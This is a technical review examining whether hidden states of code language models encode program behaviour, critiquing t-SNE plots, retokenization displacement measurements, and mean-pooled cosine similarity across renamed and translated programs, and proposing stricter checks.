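A hidden state can record both how a program is written and what it does. The separate clusters are therefore not evidence that the model fails to represent the program's behaviour, and recording surface form is not a defect in a model that has to write code. But the plot contains no edits that change the program's behaviour, so it cannot show whether the hidden states record behaviour too.

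Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has four entries. The first has the same large value for every program, the second varies with naming, the third with spacing, and the fourth with what the program does.

| Program | Hidden state | Cosine similarity to original | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | – |
| Renamed | (10, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.9988 | (0, 0.5, 0, 0) |
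| Spaces added | (10, 0, 0.5, 0) | 0.9988 | (0, 0, 0.5, 0) |
| Plus changed to minus | (10, 0, 0, 0.2) | 0.9998 | (0, 0, 0, 0.2) |

Both rewrites have almost perfect cosine similarity to the original, yet their difference vectors are perpendicular. As in the earlier examples, the shared first entry raises the cosines but cancels in the subtraction. If other programs behave much like this one, t-SNE will draw two well-separated clusters. High similarity in the middle layers is therefore compatible with clear clusters.

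The meaning-changing edit has the highest similarity of the three, although it is the only one that changes what the program does.

A second invented model gives the same states for the first three programs but (10, 0, 0, 0) for the last, so the changed sign has no effect on its states. A plot of naming and spacing rewrites would look the same for both models, so it can't be evidence that either represents code meaning.

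The plot also doesn't show how far the states moved. If every difference vector were a thousand times shorter, t-SNE would make its bell curves a thousand times narrower and calculate the same neighbour probabilities. The renamed program's state in the table would then be (10, 0.0005, 0, 0). For most practical purposes the representation would be invariant to the renaming, but the clusters would be just as clear.

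### What t-SNE distorts

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) tests t-SNE on artificial data with known structure. In one test, one cluster was ten times as spread out as the other, but the two looked about the same size in the plot. t-SNE adjusts its distance scale to local density, which expands dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones. The size of a cluster in TokDrift's plots therefore can't be used to judge how consistently a rule moves the hidden state.

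Distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot can also be misleading. In a test with three clusters of 50 points each, where one pair was five times as far apart as another, t-SNE showed the layout well at a perplexity of 50. With 200 points per cluster, it didn't show the layout well at any perplexity tested. So if the clusters for two rules are close together in a plot, that may be only weak evidence that the rules have similar effects.

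At low perplexity, t-SNE can show clusters in random data. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted 500 random points in 100 dimensions, which formed pronounced clumps at perplexity 2 but looked evenly spread at perplexity 30. TokDrift uses a perplexity of 70, so such clumps are less of a concern, and random clumps would not match the rule labels.

More recent work concerns how strongly the data cluster in the first place. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that the plot is no reliable guide to this. The reason lies in the formula for neighbour probabilities. Add a constant *C* to every squared distance, and each exponential, above and below the line, shrinks by the same factor:

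$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{D + C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{D}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same and so does the plot. But if *C* is large, all the vectors are now almost equally far apart. To measure clustering, Bergam and colleagues use the silhouette score. It compares a point's average distance to its own cluster, *a*, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, *b*:

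$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means tight clusters with wide gaps, and 0 means no separation. They showed that for any clustered dataset, there is another with exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots but an average score that is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. They built such a dataset for a well-known set of measurements on 2,638 single cells, and its plot was hard to tell from the plot of the real data.

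This matters for the constant-offset defence. Take two rules whose offsets *r* have length 1 and are perpendicular, and suppose each $e_i$ has length 7 and is perpendicular to both offsets and to every other $e_i$. (These numbers are invented too.) Then:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Distance between vectors from the same rule | 9.90 |
| Distance between vectors from different rules | 10.00 |
| Silhouette score | 0.01 |
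| Shared fraction, large sample | 2% |

The squared distances are 98 within a rule and 100 between rules. Reducing both by 98 gives 0 and 2 without changing the t-SNE plot, so the plot is the same as it would be if all the vectors from one rule were identical. Subtracting the rule's offset would remove only 2% of the squared length of the movement, though someone looking at the plot would expect it to undo the rewrite.

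Real difference vectors will be less regular than in this example, but random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, and Bergam and colleagues point out that many high-dimensional datasets have almost equal distances between points. They also acknowledge that ignoring a constant may help by filtering out noise. The clusters in the example exist, and a classifier with enough data could find them, but the plot misrepresents how strong they are.

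t-SNE plots of this kind of data can also be unstable. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by at most about 1%, and got strikingly different plots depending on which changes they chose. Manipulating TokDrift's data in this way would take deliberate effort, so their result is no reason to think its clusters are an accident. They also cite earlier proofs that t-SNE draws separate clusters when the data contain sufficiently well-separated ones.

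t-SNE hides outliers. When Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with everyone else, while PCA kept most of them apart. This matters for studying code meaning because a rewrite that broke a program might shift the hidden state in an unusual way, and t-SNE could easily plot that shift inside the cluster for its rewrite rule.

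The other result concerns points near the middle of the data. The experiment used 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, plus one point at the overall average. In that many dimensions, the added point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. The plot was more robust on a set of 2,225 news articles, where it took 220 added points to halve the silhouette score. A rewrite that barely moves the hidden state has a difference vector close to zero, and in the example above the zero vector is 7.07 from every other vector, nearer than any of them are to each other. So if the model were invariant to a fair number of rewrites, those rewrites might blur the clusters in the plot, and a reader could mistake this for a poor representation.

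Changing the plotting method would not remove every error. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) treat a dataset as a network that links neighbouring points, and ask how many dimensions a drawing needs to keep neighbours closer together than other pairs. They cite a 1989 result that, from 37 points upwards, almost all networks need at least one dimension for every 15 points, or 100 dimensions for 1,500 points. A typical network in that result links about half of all pairs, far more than a normal list of near neighbours. But Snoeck and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions also grows, though much more slowly, for most networks in which each point has the same small number of neighbours, and that strong clusters don't remove the problem. Some points in TokDrift's plots almost certainly have the wrong neighbours,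 though whole groups could still be in the right place.

Specialists disagree about how much this matters. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) report in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that critics have compared such plots to reading tea leaves, but defend them as a way to find unexpected patterns and catch problems such as wrong labels or duplicated samples. In their view, a plot generates a hypothesis that researchers should then test by other means. TokDrift's plots are a good start when used that way. They suggest that each rule moves the hidden state in a characteristic direction, but "confirms" is too strong a word for what they show about semantic information.

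### Language, tokens and places in the program

Even a perfectly accurate plot would not show what the points in each cluster share besides the rewrite rule. The most obvious candidate is the programming language, since every naming rule and 12 of the 16 spacing rules in the third plot apply to only one language.

Subtracting the state before a rewrite from the state after it removes anything the two share, so a fixed component that marks the code as Java would cancel. But the same kind of edit may move the state differently in the two languages. For example, a snake_case name is odd in Java but normal in Python. So when a Java rule and a Python rule form separate clusters, we can't tell from the plot whether the rule or the language is responsible. It would help to check whether the Java and Python points fall together for each of the four spacing rules that apply to both languages.

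The hidden state also comes from different tokens under different rules. These examples come from the splits Li and colleagues list, where ␣ marks a space and ↵ marks a line break inside a token.

| Where the rule adds a space | Language | Last token before | Last token after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a minus sign | Python | `[::-` | `␣-` |
| Before an opening square bracket | Python | `)[` | `␣[` |
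| Between `)` and a colon | Python | `():↵` | `␣:↵` |
| Between `++` and `)` | Java | `++)` | `␣)` |
| Between an operator and a semicolon | Java | `++;` | `␣;` |

For many spacing rules, the last token after the rewrite is almost enough to identify the rule. A middle layer that kept some trace of each token's identity would therefore produce separate clusters without combining information across the program. The split between naming and spacing rules could arise similarly, because the last token is always a piece of a name for naming rules but is punctuation for 13 of the 16 spacing rules.

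The rules also apply in different parts of a program. A space between `++` and `)` nearly always falls at the end of a `for` loop's header. A space between `.` and `*` falls in an import line near the top of a Java file, and one between `)` and `:` falls at the end of a line that opens a block. Some rules don't apply to some programs. Because attention mixes in the preceding code, that code could affect how the hidden state changes after a rewrite.

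The naming rules within one language are a fairer comparison, because they rewrite the same names in the same programs. Converting `string_xor` to camelCase gives `stringXor`, and converting it to PascalCase gives `StringXor`. Only the first letter differs, and the last token will often be the same for both. If these two rules separate in a middle layer, their last tokens can't explain it, and attention must have carried the capitalization of the first letter to the end of the name. That capitalization is still surface form. Li and colleagues describe the naming rules as clearly distinguishable but do not discuss particular pairs.

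### Checks that would help

Li and colleagues could resolve most of these uncertainties with data they already have. Only the last of the following checks requires new edits.

1. **Classify the raw vectors.** Train a linear classifier to identify the rule from the full difference vector, and test it on programs that were absent from training. This avoids t-SNE's distortions and yields an error rate. The bug-fixing and code-description benchmarks draw on the same 164 problems, in both Java and Python, so all versions of a problem must go into either the training set or the test set. The groups also need equal weight. Spacing rules account for 85% of the altered inputs, so a classifier that always answered "spacing" would look quite accurate.

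2. **Shuffle the labels.** A linear classifier on vectors with 5,000 entries can usually fit any labels at all on up to 5,001 examples, so success on the training data means nothing. After retraining on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy on the test programs should drop to chance. If it stays higher, the test set probably contains near copies of training examples. Near copies must receive the same random label, or this check will miss them.

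3. **Keep language and token fixed.** Run the classifier on Java alone and on Python alone. Three of the rules that apply to Java end on the same token, `␣)`, after the rewrite. If the classifier can still tell these three apart, the identity of the final token is not the whole explanation. The tokens before the rewrite still differ, so it would be worth classifying the states after the rewrite on their own as well.

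4. **Repeat this at every layer.** Li and colleagues plotted one middle layer on the assumption that it best captures semantic information. Without the other layers, there is no way to tell whether the clusters are special to the middle. The input layer is the most useful comparison, since any separation there comes from the tokens alone. If accuracy is high at the input and falls towards the middle, the model is discarding surface form as it goes. If accuracy stays level, the middle layers have kept it. The shared fraction at each layer would add how much of the movement a constant offset could undo.

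5. **Add meaning-changing edits of equal size.** For the rule that turns `i++)` into `i++ )`, a suitable partner is `i--)`, which makes the loop count in the wrong direction. The two edits share a language and a place in the program, and both alter very little text. The researcher would then train a classifier to separate meaning-changing edits from meaning-preserving ones, and test it on kinds of edit that it has not seen, such as a `<` that becomes `<=`. Otherwise it could succeed by learning that `--` is a bad sign.

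The first four checks measure how well the layer records surface form, and only the fifth tests for code meaning. In the four-entry example, the two invented models would get identical results on the first four checks. On the fifth, a classifier could succeed with the first model by using the fourth entry, but the second model has no entry it could use.

A failure on the fifth check would be harder to interpret than a success. The effect of an edit often depends on later code, which the hidden state at the edited fragment cannot reflect. One would therefore have to examine hidden states at later tokens too before concluding that the model does not represent the change in behaviour.

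## Same text, different tokens: how far hidden states move

Li and colleagues' similarity curve for TokDrift mixes the effects of changed text and changed tokens. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) changed only the tokens, giving the model a different token sequence that spells the same prompt byte for byte.

### Cutting the same text differently

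A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, called the canonical tokenization, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. For example, a vocabulary that contains `probable` may also contain `prob` and `able`, which together spell the same word. Jain and colleagues call switching from the canonical split to another one "retokenization". They gave each token in a prompt a fixed probability of being replaced by a random sequence of shorter tokens that spell the same text.

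Retokenization is a cleaner intervention than renaming or spacing because it can't change what the program does. The text is the same, so there is no rewrite rule that might leave a variable undefined, and no odd name or rare string like `) .` to explain the result. If the hidden state moves, the tokens are responsible. (The prompt does get longer, which shifts later tokens to new positions, but that is also a change in the tokens.)

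Because the surface form never changes, this experiment can't show whether a model represents code meaning independently of surface form. A model could reconstruct a program's exact characters without representing what the program does, and still be perfectly invariant to retokenization. Such a model might give the two summing functions, `total_price` and `f`, completely unrelated hidden states.

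### Shift and scatter

The prompts came from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems. Each prompt contains a function's first line and a docstring, which describes in English what the function should do. The model has to write the rest. Jain and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They gave each token a 50% chance of being split. For each retokenization $\mu$ and layer $l$, they calculated the displacement from the canonical state:

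$$x_l^{\mu} = h_l^{\mu} - h_l^{0}$$

This is a difference vector, with the canonical prompt as "before". They summarised the displacements from $S$ retokenizations with two numbers, where $D$ is the number of entries in a hidden state:

$$\text{mean displacement} = \lVert \langle x_l \rangle \rVert, \qquad \langle x_l \rangle = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{\mu} x_l^{\mu}$$

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{(D-1)S}\sum_{\mu} \lVert x_l^{\mu} - \langle x_l \rangle \rVert^2$$

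The first number measures a systematic shift and the second measures scatter. Suppose a hidden state has two entries and there are four retokenizations, each of which moves the state by a distance of 5:

| Displacements | Mean displacement | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) all four times | 5 | 0 |
| (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5), (0, −5) | 0 | 25 |
| (4, 3), (4, −3), (4, 3), (4, −3) | 4 | 9 |

In the first row, the state moves the same way however the text is split, so a constant offset would undo the change. In the second row, the movement depends entirely on the split, and these four retokenizations would appear to have no effect if we looked only at the mean displacement.

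Together the two numbers give the shared fraction from the discussion of t-SNE, the part of the squared movement that a constant offset accounts for:

$$\text{shared fraction} = \frac{\text{mean displacement}^2}{\text{mean displacement}^2 + (D-1)\,\text{variance}}$$

The variance is multiplied by $D-1$, so its effect is easy to underestimate. In a model with 4,096 entries per state, a mean displacement of 5 and a variance of 0.1 would give a shared fraction of about 6%. Jain and colleagues plot the mean displacement and the variance separately and do not combine them.

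### Layers and training

During pretraining, the mean displacement and the variance both fell substantially in the early and middle layers, but neither reached zero. OLMo-2 saw only canonical tokenizations in training, so it must have learned this partial invariance as a by-product of predicting text.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard decoder-only models, two different token sequences almost surely produce different final states at the last token. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions form a set of parameter values with probability zero, and the paper also shows that ordinary training does not lead into that set. The theorem applies to two tokenizations of the same text, and to a program and its renamed version, because each pair consists of different token sequences. Since some displacement is therefore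 guaranteed, only its size can be informative.

At the final layer, numbered 32, the mean displacement grew during training. Layer 32 differs from layer 31 by a single operation, called RMS normalization, which divides each state by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g_i$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

Normalization can reverse a trend. Here is an invented case with two entries and all gains equal to 1:

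| Stage of training | Canonical state | Retokenized state | Displacement before normalization | Displacement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (30, 40) | (40, 30) | 14.1 | 0.40 |
| Late | (3, 4) | (4.8, 1.4) | 3.2 | 0.89 |

The displacement before normalization fell by more than three quarters, but only because the states became ten times shorter. The angle between them grew, and because normalization rescales the states to a similar length, the wider angle produces a larger displacement. Gains that increase during training would have a similar effect. No attention or feed-forward block comes between layers 31 and 32, so the growth at the end is not evidence that a late stage of computation separates the splits.

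Part of the shrinkage in earlier layers could also reflect shorter states, because Jain and colleagues do not divide the displacement by the length of the state. Dividing by that length at every checkpoint would show whether it does. The growth at layer 32 still matters for the output, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the normalized state.

### Rebuilding words from fragments

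Independent evidence suggests that models undo unusual splits, mostly in their early layers. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) took words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token, split them at random into two to five tokens, and compared the hidden state at the last fragment with the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary. By layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the whole word in over 80% of cases.

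They also found a likely mechanism. In the first two or three layers, the last fragment attends strongly to the earlier fragments, and feed-forward blocks then add a vector that resembles the whole word. For words such as "eating", split into `eat` and `ing`, removing those feed-forward updates cut the recovery rate from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random updates had almost no effect.

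Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located more precisely where models rebuild words from fragments by copying activations from one run of the model into another. In Llama-2-7B, the state after layer 2 contained most of what the model needed to rebuild a word split into two fragments. Words split into six fragments took until layer 6. In the models with rotary position encoding, now the usual way of representing token order, rebuilding took between one and five layers.

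The model sometimes fails to rebuild a word from its pieces. Splitting "advanced" into `ad` and `vanced` barely changed the next-word predictions, but splitting it into `advance` and `d` led to predictions such as "raft" and "iet", as if the `d` had begun a new word. Busigin and Pinter scored each split by the cosine similarity between its hidden state and the whole word's. They compared the states two layers before the end of the model because the last layer reshapes the state for predicting the next token. The most probable next token was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time in the top fifth of scores and 24% of the time in the bottom fifth, so hidden-state similarity predicts behaviour at least in this case.

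Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested the extreme case of one token per character. They removed the direction of the recovered word from the hidden states, from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell sharply when they started at an early layer, but hardly at all when they started at a late one. Starting earlier also means intervening at more layers, which may explain some of the difference. Blocking attention between a word's characters in the first five layers reduced word recovery.

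The share of original tokens a model recovers is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it loses, at least between model families. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 54% of the original tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points.

Most of this work uses English words. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested 27 languages and found that models were more sensitive to retokenization in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Tokenizers also break up names like `sortedLst`, which are common in code, so results for common English words may overstate how robust models are to retokenized code.

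Word rebuilding probably explains much of the shrinkage in OLMo-2. A copying test by Jain and colleagues further supports this explanation. The model predicted a Wikipedia passage in canonical tokens, with or without a retokenized copy of the passage before it. The copy reduced average surprisal from about 2.5 nats per token to about 0.06 (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so the model had evidently recovered the words from their fragments.

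### Effects on HumanEval answers

To see whether the remaining differences affect the output, Jain and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B on 151 versions of each HumanEval prompt: the canonical one and 30 retokenizations at each of five splitting rates. As in TokDrift, generation was deterministic, so only the split could change the model's answer. They compared the results with answers sampled at random using the canonical prompt. The model failed many problems more often under retokenization, and failures increased with the splitting rate. But it solved a few problems only with a retokenized prompt.

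In a closer look at five problems, only 20 of 1,280 retokenizations (256 per problem) led to a correct program. Starting from these, the researchers joined pairs of neighbouring tokens one at a time and kept each change only if the new program still passed its tests. This produced 459 more successful retokenizations for three of the problems. For the other two, every join they tried made the program fail, although the text of the prompt stayed the same. The model rarely solves these problems, so its answers were probably borderline. The same may be true of many answers that flipped in TokDrift.

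OLMo-2 is also unusually sensitive to retokenization. In *Broken Tokens?*, its instruction-tuned 7B version kept 73.1% of its performance under random retokenization, the least of the three models tested, while Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7%. Unusual splits can also improve performance, as when giving Llama-3.1-8B one token per character raised its accuracy at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%. Perhaps the remaining difference in hidden states sometimes carries useful detail about spelling.

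These results don't show whether larger displacements are linked to wrong answers. Jain and colleagues measured hidden states in the pretraining checkpoints but HumanEval answers mostly in the instruction-tuned model, and they do not report whether the model failed on the prompts whose hidden states moved furthest.

### Typos shrink too

As a baseline, Jain and colleagues added typos to the prompts' docstrings, left the function's first line intact, and tokenized the prompts in the normal way. Each typo either doubled a letter or replaced it with one next to it on the keyboard. As with retokenization, the mean displacement settled over pretraining in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew.

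So displacement can shrink even when the text has changed. One explanation is that the model learns to repair typos. When Kaplan and colleagues misspelled words instead of splitting them, the hidden state still matched the correct word in about 40% of cases. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that the middle layers of all the models it studied contain many neurons that respond to typos, and suggests that these layers help fix the typos. If so, the typo result is mildly encouraging, since a misspelled instruction usually describes the same program.

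But typos change the tokens as well as the text, so they don't isolate a change of text. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) points out that editing a character makes the tokenizer split the word again, which can change the token sequence more than deleting a whole word. Models may hardly distinguish typos from retokenization. In *Broken Tokens?*, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B could repeat a retokenized word 92.0% of the time. But when it was shown a retokenized word and a real misspelling and asked which was misspelled, it was right only 55.8% of the time, close to chance. On HumanEval, typos did less harm than retokenization, even though retokenization leaves the text unchanged.

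Another explanation is that training makes the last token's state less sensitive to any small change earlier in the prompt, whether or not the change affects the meaning. This is quite plausible because a HumanEval prompt ends just after the docstring, where the next thing to write is nearly always an indented line, so states at that point could be similar for all 164 problems. The displacement should therefore be compared with the distance between the states of two unrelated problems. If that distance shrinks just as fast during training, the model has not become any better at recognising that two prompts are the same.

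The baseline also needs edits that change the task. One HumanEval problem is to return the even digits between two numbers "in ascending order". Changing "ascending" to "descending" alters one word but requires a different program. It would be evidence that the model represents the task if the displacement for such edits stayed large during training while the displacements for typos and retokenizations shrank. Even then, the evidence would be about the meaning of an English instruction rather than of code, because the model has not yet generated the function when it processes the prompt's last token.

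## Renamed variables and translated programs: similarity in the middle layers

Jain and colleagues changed a prompt's tokens but not its text, so their experiment couldn't test independence from surface form. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) compared programs that behaved the same but had very different text. They replaced a program's names with random strings, and they also compared solutions to the same problem in different programming languages. They concluded that the middle layers represent a program's logic in a form that doesn't depend on the language. They presented the work at FSE, a software engineering conference, in July 2026.

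Programs that solve the same problem have similar vectors in the middle layers, but those layers also encode surface form, and high similarity does not show that two programs behave alike. The evidence therefore does not establish that the model represents code meaning independently of surface form.

### Random names and five languages

The programs come from HumanEval-X, which has solutions to the HumanEval problems in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. For the renaming experiment, Yin and colleagues replaced local variables, parameters and other user-defined names with random strings of two to seven letters and digits. They left keywords and library names unchanged, ran the original tests, and kept only the functions that still passed. This renaming is harsher than TokDrift's because the new names give no clue to what the program does.

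The translation experiment used pairs of solutions to the same problem, written in two languages such as Python and Java. The two solutions differ in keywords, type declarations and layout, but they may share variable names and constants.

Both experiments compared two programs at each layer by averaging each program's hidden states over all its tokens, then taking the cosine similarity of the two averages. The models were the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which are not instruction-tuned. For both renamed and translated programs, similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8–15 of the Llama model and 31–43 of the Qwen model. "Middle" is a loose description of these layers, since the Llama band covers roughly the second quarter of the network and the Qwen band starts about halfway up.

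TokDrift compares only the tokens that changed, so its similarity curve starts near zero. An average over all the tokens in a function also includes those that stayed the same. In a simplified example, a function has 100 tokens, 30 of them in names, and all the embeddings are perpendicular and equally long. After renaming, 70 tokens still match, so the two averages have a cosine similarity of 0.70 before any layer has processed the code.

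### What makes a "concept layer"

Yin and colleagues also found fairly high similarity in the early layers, so similarity alone could not single out the middle layers, and they added a test of syntax. A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, whose nodes have types such as "function definition" or "`for` statement". At each layer, the team trained a linear probe to predict a token's node type from its hidden state. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and then recovered.

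Both minima lie inside the bands of high similarity. Yin and colleagues call these bands "concept layers" because their vectors change little when the surface form changes, and detailed syntax is hard to read from them. In their account, the early layers parse the code, the middle layers represent the algorithm, and the late layers turn it back into the syntax of a particular language.

The syntax probe is weaker evidence than it looks. The token `for` nearly determines its own node type, so a probe on the early layers can do well just by recognising tokens. As attention mixes in context, the token becomes harder to identify and accuracy may fall, even if the model still represents the program's structure in another way. Even the layer with the lowest accuracy can score well above chance.

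### What unrelated programs score

A similarity of 0.95 between a program and its translation means little if two unrelated programs are just as similar. Yin and colleagues give no baseline for unrelated programs with their similarity curves. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) measured one on three other code models in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*. They took competitive programming solutions in 11 languages, averaged the hidden states over tokens as Yin and colleagues did, and compared 10,000 random pairs at every layer.

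| Model | Cosine similarity of random pairs, range across layers |
|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.74–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.84–0.95 |

Hidden states in these models share a common direction. By the formula given earlier, a similarity of 0.74 implies that this shared component is about 1.7 times as long as the rest of the vector, and 0.97 implies 5.7 times. In CodeLlama, the baseline is lowest around the middle layers. If that were also true of the models Yin and colleagues used, their result would be stronger, because the baseline could not explain a peak in the middle. But the baseline varies a lot by model and layer, so it has to be measured in the same model.

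A few very large entries can produce much of the common direction, because cosine similarity sums one term per entry. If two vectors each have 4,096 unrelated entries with magnitudes of about 1, the terms nearly cancel. Setting the same entry to 150 in both vectors raises their similarity from about 0 to 0.85. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) showed that a few such "rogue dimensions" dominate the similarity of any two tokens in the language models it examined.

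The problem may be worse for Qwen than for Llama. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found entries of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large entries in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that these entries appear at every token in Qwen2.5 models and grow with model size. An entry that is large only in the middle layers would make the hidden states of any two programs more similar there, and could produce a plateau like the one in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

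Averaging over tokens raises the baseline further. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, treat each token's state as a shared vector $\mu$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of its $d$ entries. The noise partly cancels in an average, but $\mu$ does not. For two unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected similarity is about

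$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \rho/m}\,\sqrt{1 + \rho/n}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

They tested this on random vectors with $d$ = 4,096, $\sigma$ = 1 and a shared vector of length 10, so $\rho$ is about 41. With those values, the formula gives:

| Tokens in each text | Expected similarity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |

These numbers do not come from a model or program. Real tokens in one program are not independent, so averaging preserves some of what they have in common, which is what a researcher wants to compare. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) found that modern text encoders lose little information through averaging, but that the pretrained models behind them, the kind Yin and colleagues used, tend to be more prone to such losses.

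Length matters most in comparisons between languages. In the data Diera and colleagues used, the average Python solution has 279 characters and the average Rust solution has 1,705. In four code models, Mitra and Kumar compared how close other languages are to Python with how close they are to one another. The ratio of token counts alone explained 52 to 75% of the variation in this comparison between problems. When they instead used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares matching tokens rather than averages, Python no longer stood out, but the languages still looked similar, with a score of 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 0.65 for CodeLlama-7B.

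Those scores are also hard to interpret because Mitra and Kumar compared only tokens spelled the same in both programs, which should have similar states anyway, and reported no CKA score for unrelated programs. Their printed formula also omits the usual step of subtracting the average, so a shared direction could inflate CKA too.

### Results that include a baseline

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-SFT*, show how to correct for the baseline. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and compared 312 programs, each translated into Go, PHP and Ruby. At each layer they subtracted the similarity of non-matching programs from that of matching ones:

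$$\text{adjusted similarity} = \cos(\text{program}, \text{its translation}) - \cos(\text{program}, \text{another program's translation})$$

Subtracting the similarity between unrelated programs can turn an apparent rise in similarity between layers into a fall. If matching programs score 0.90 in an early layer and 0.95 in a middle layer, while unrelated programs score 0.60 and 0.92, the adjusted similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.03.

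In Wu and colleagues' data, however, the adjusted similarity was still highest in the middle layers. Retrieval accuracy, the share of programs that were closer to their own translation than to any other program's translation, was also highest there. Random guessing would succeed about once in 312 attempts. Diera and colleagues restricted solutions to 200–800 characters and removed the common direction, then also subtracted the similarity of mismatched pairs. The remaining similarity between solutions to the same problem was positive, and it was strongest in the middle layers and those somewhat after them.

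The peak that Yin and colleagues found is therefore probably not just an artefact of cosine similarity. Their own clone-detection test, which looks for pairs of programs that do the same thing with different code, supports this. They called a pair a clone if the similarity of its averaged vectors exceeded a threshold chosen on separate validation data. Because the threshold adapts to the baseline similarity, two unrelated programs can score 0.9 without being misclassified, as long as clones score higher.

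They measured success with F1, which combines the share of reported clones that are real with the share of real clones that the method finds.

| Model | Best layer | F1 from hidden states | F1 from asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 0.823 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 38 | about 0.86 | 0.768 |

The best layers fall inside the two "concept layer" bands, so the vectors there tell different programs apart better than vectors from other layers. Beating the prompted answers is less impressive, because calling every pair a clone would give an F1 of 0.667 if half the test pairs were clones. *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) also describes prompted language models as unreliable at recognising clones across languages, and dedicated embedding models as better.

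Two programs that solve different problems usually differ in more than their exact behaviour; one may work with dates and the other with graphs. Solutions to the same problem often share constants and output strings, even when they are written in different languages. A model could therefore do well on clone detection by recognising the topic, without representing what each program returns for every input.

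### Near-identical programs that behave differently

Ruling out recognition of the topic requires a second baseline of programs that look almost the same but behave differently. Yin and colleagues don't report this one either, and their averages are poorly suited to it. In the 100-token function above, changing a plus sign to a minus sign alters one token, so the similarity at the input is 0.99, compared with 0.70 after renaming. Later layers would have to reverse that order for the similarity scores to reflect behaviour. As in the earlier four-coordinate example, an edit that breaks the program can easily score higher than one that preserves its behaviour.

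In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) built a large test of this kind for embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search. It has 939 Python tasks, each with an English description, a correct function and up to four faulty versions. Each fault is a single targeted edit, such as a wrong comparison or swapped arguments. The correct functions pass all their tests, and every faulty version fails at least one. The embedding model should place the correct function closest to the description.

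With no faulty versions in the collection, Gemini Embedding 2 ranked a correct function first for 99.3% of the tasks. This fell to 67.8% with one faulty version per task, where guessing between the two would give about 50%, and to 33.1% with all the faulty versions. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored at least one faulty version higher than the correct function in 78.4% of tasks; a random ordering of five functions would do so 80% of the time.

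The models had almost no trouble identifying the topic, but some could barely distinguish working code from broken code. Edit size doesn't seem to explain this. Across 23 configurations of embedding models, larger edits misled the models about as much as single-character edits, and adding two to four faults to one function made little difference in the four models tested. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* likewise found that security patches barely changed the vectors.

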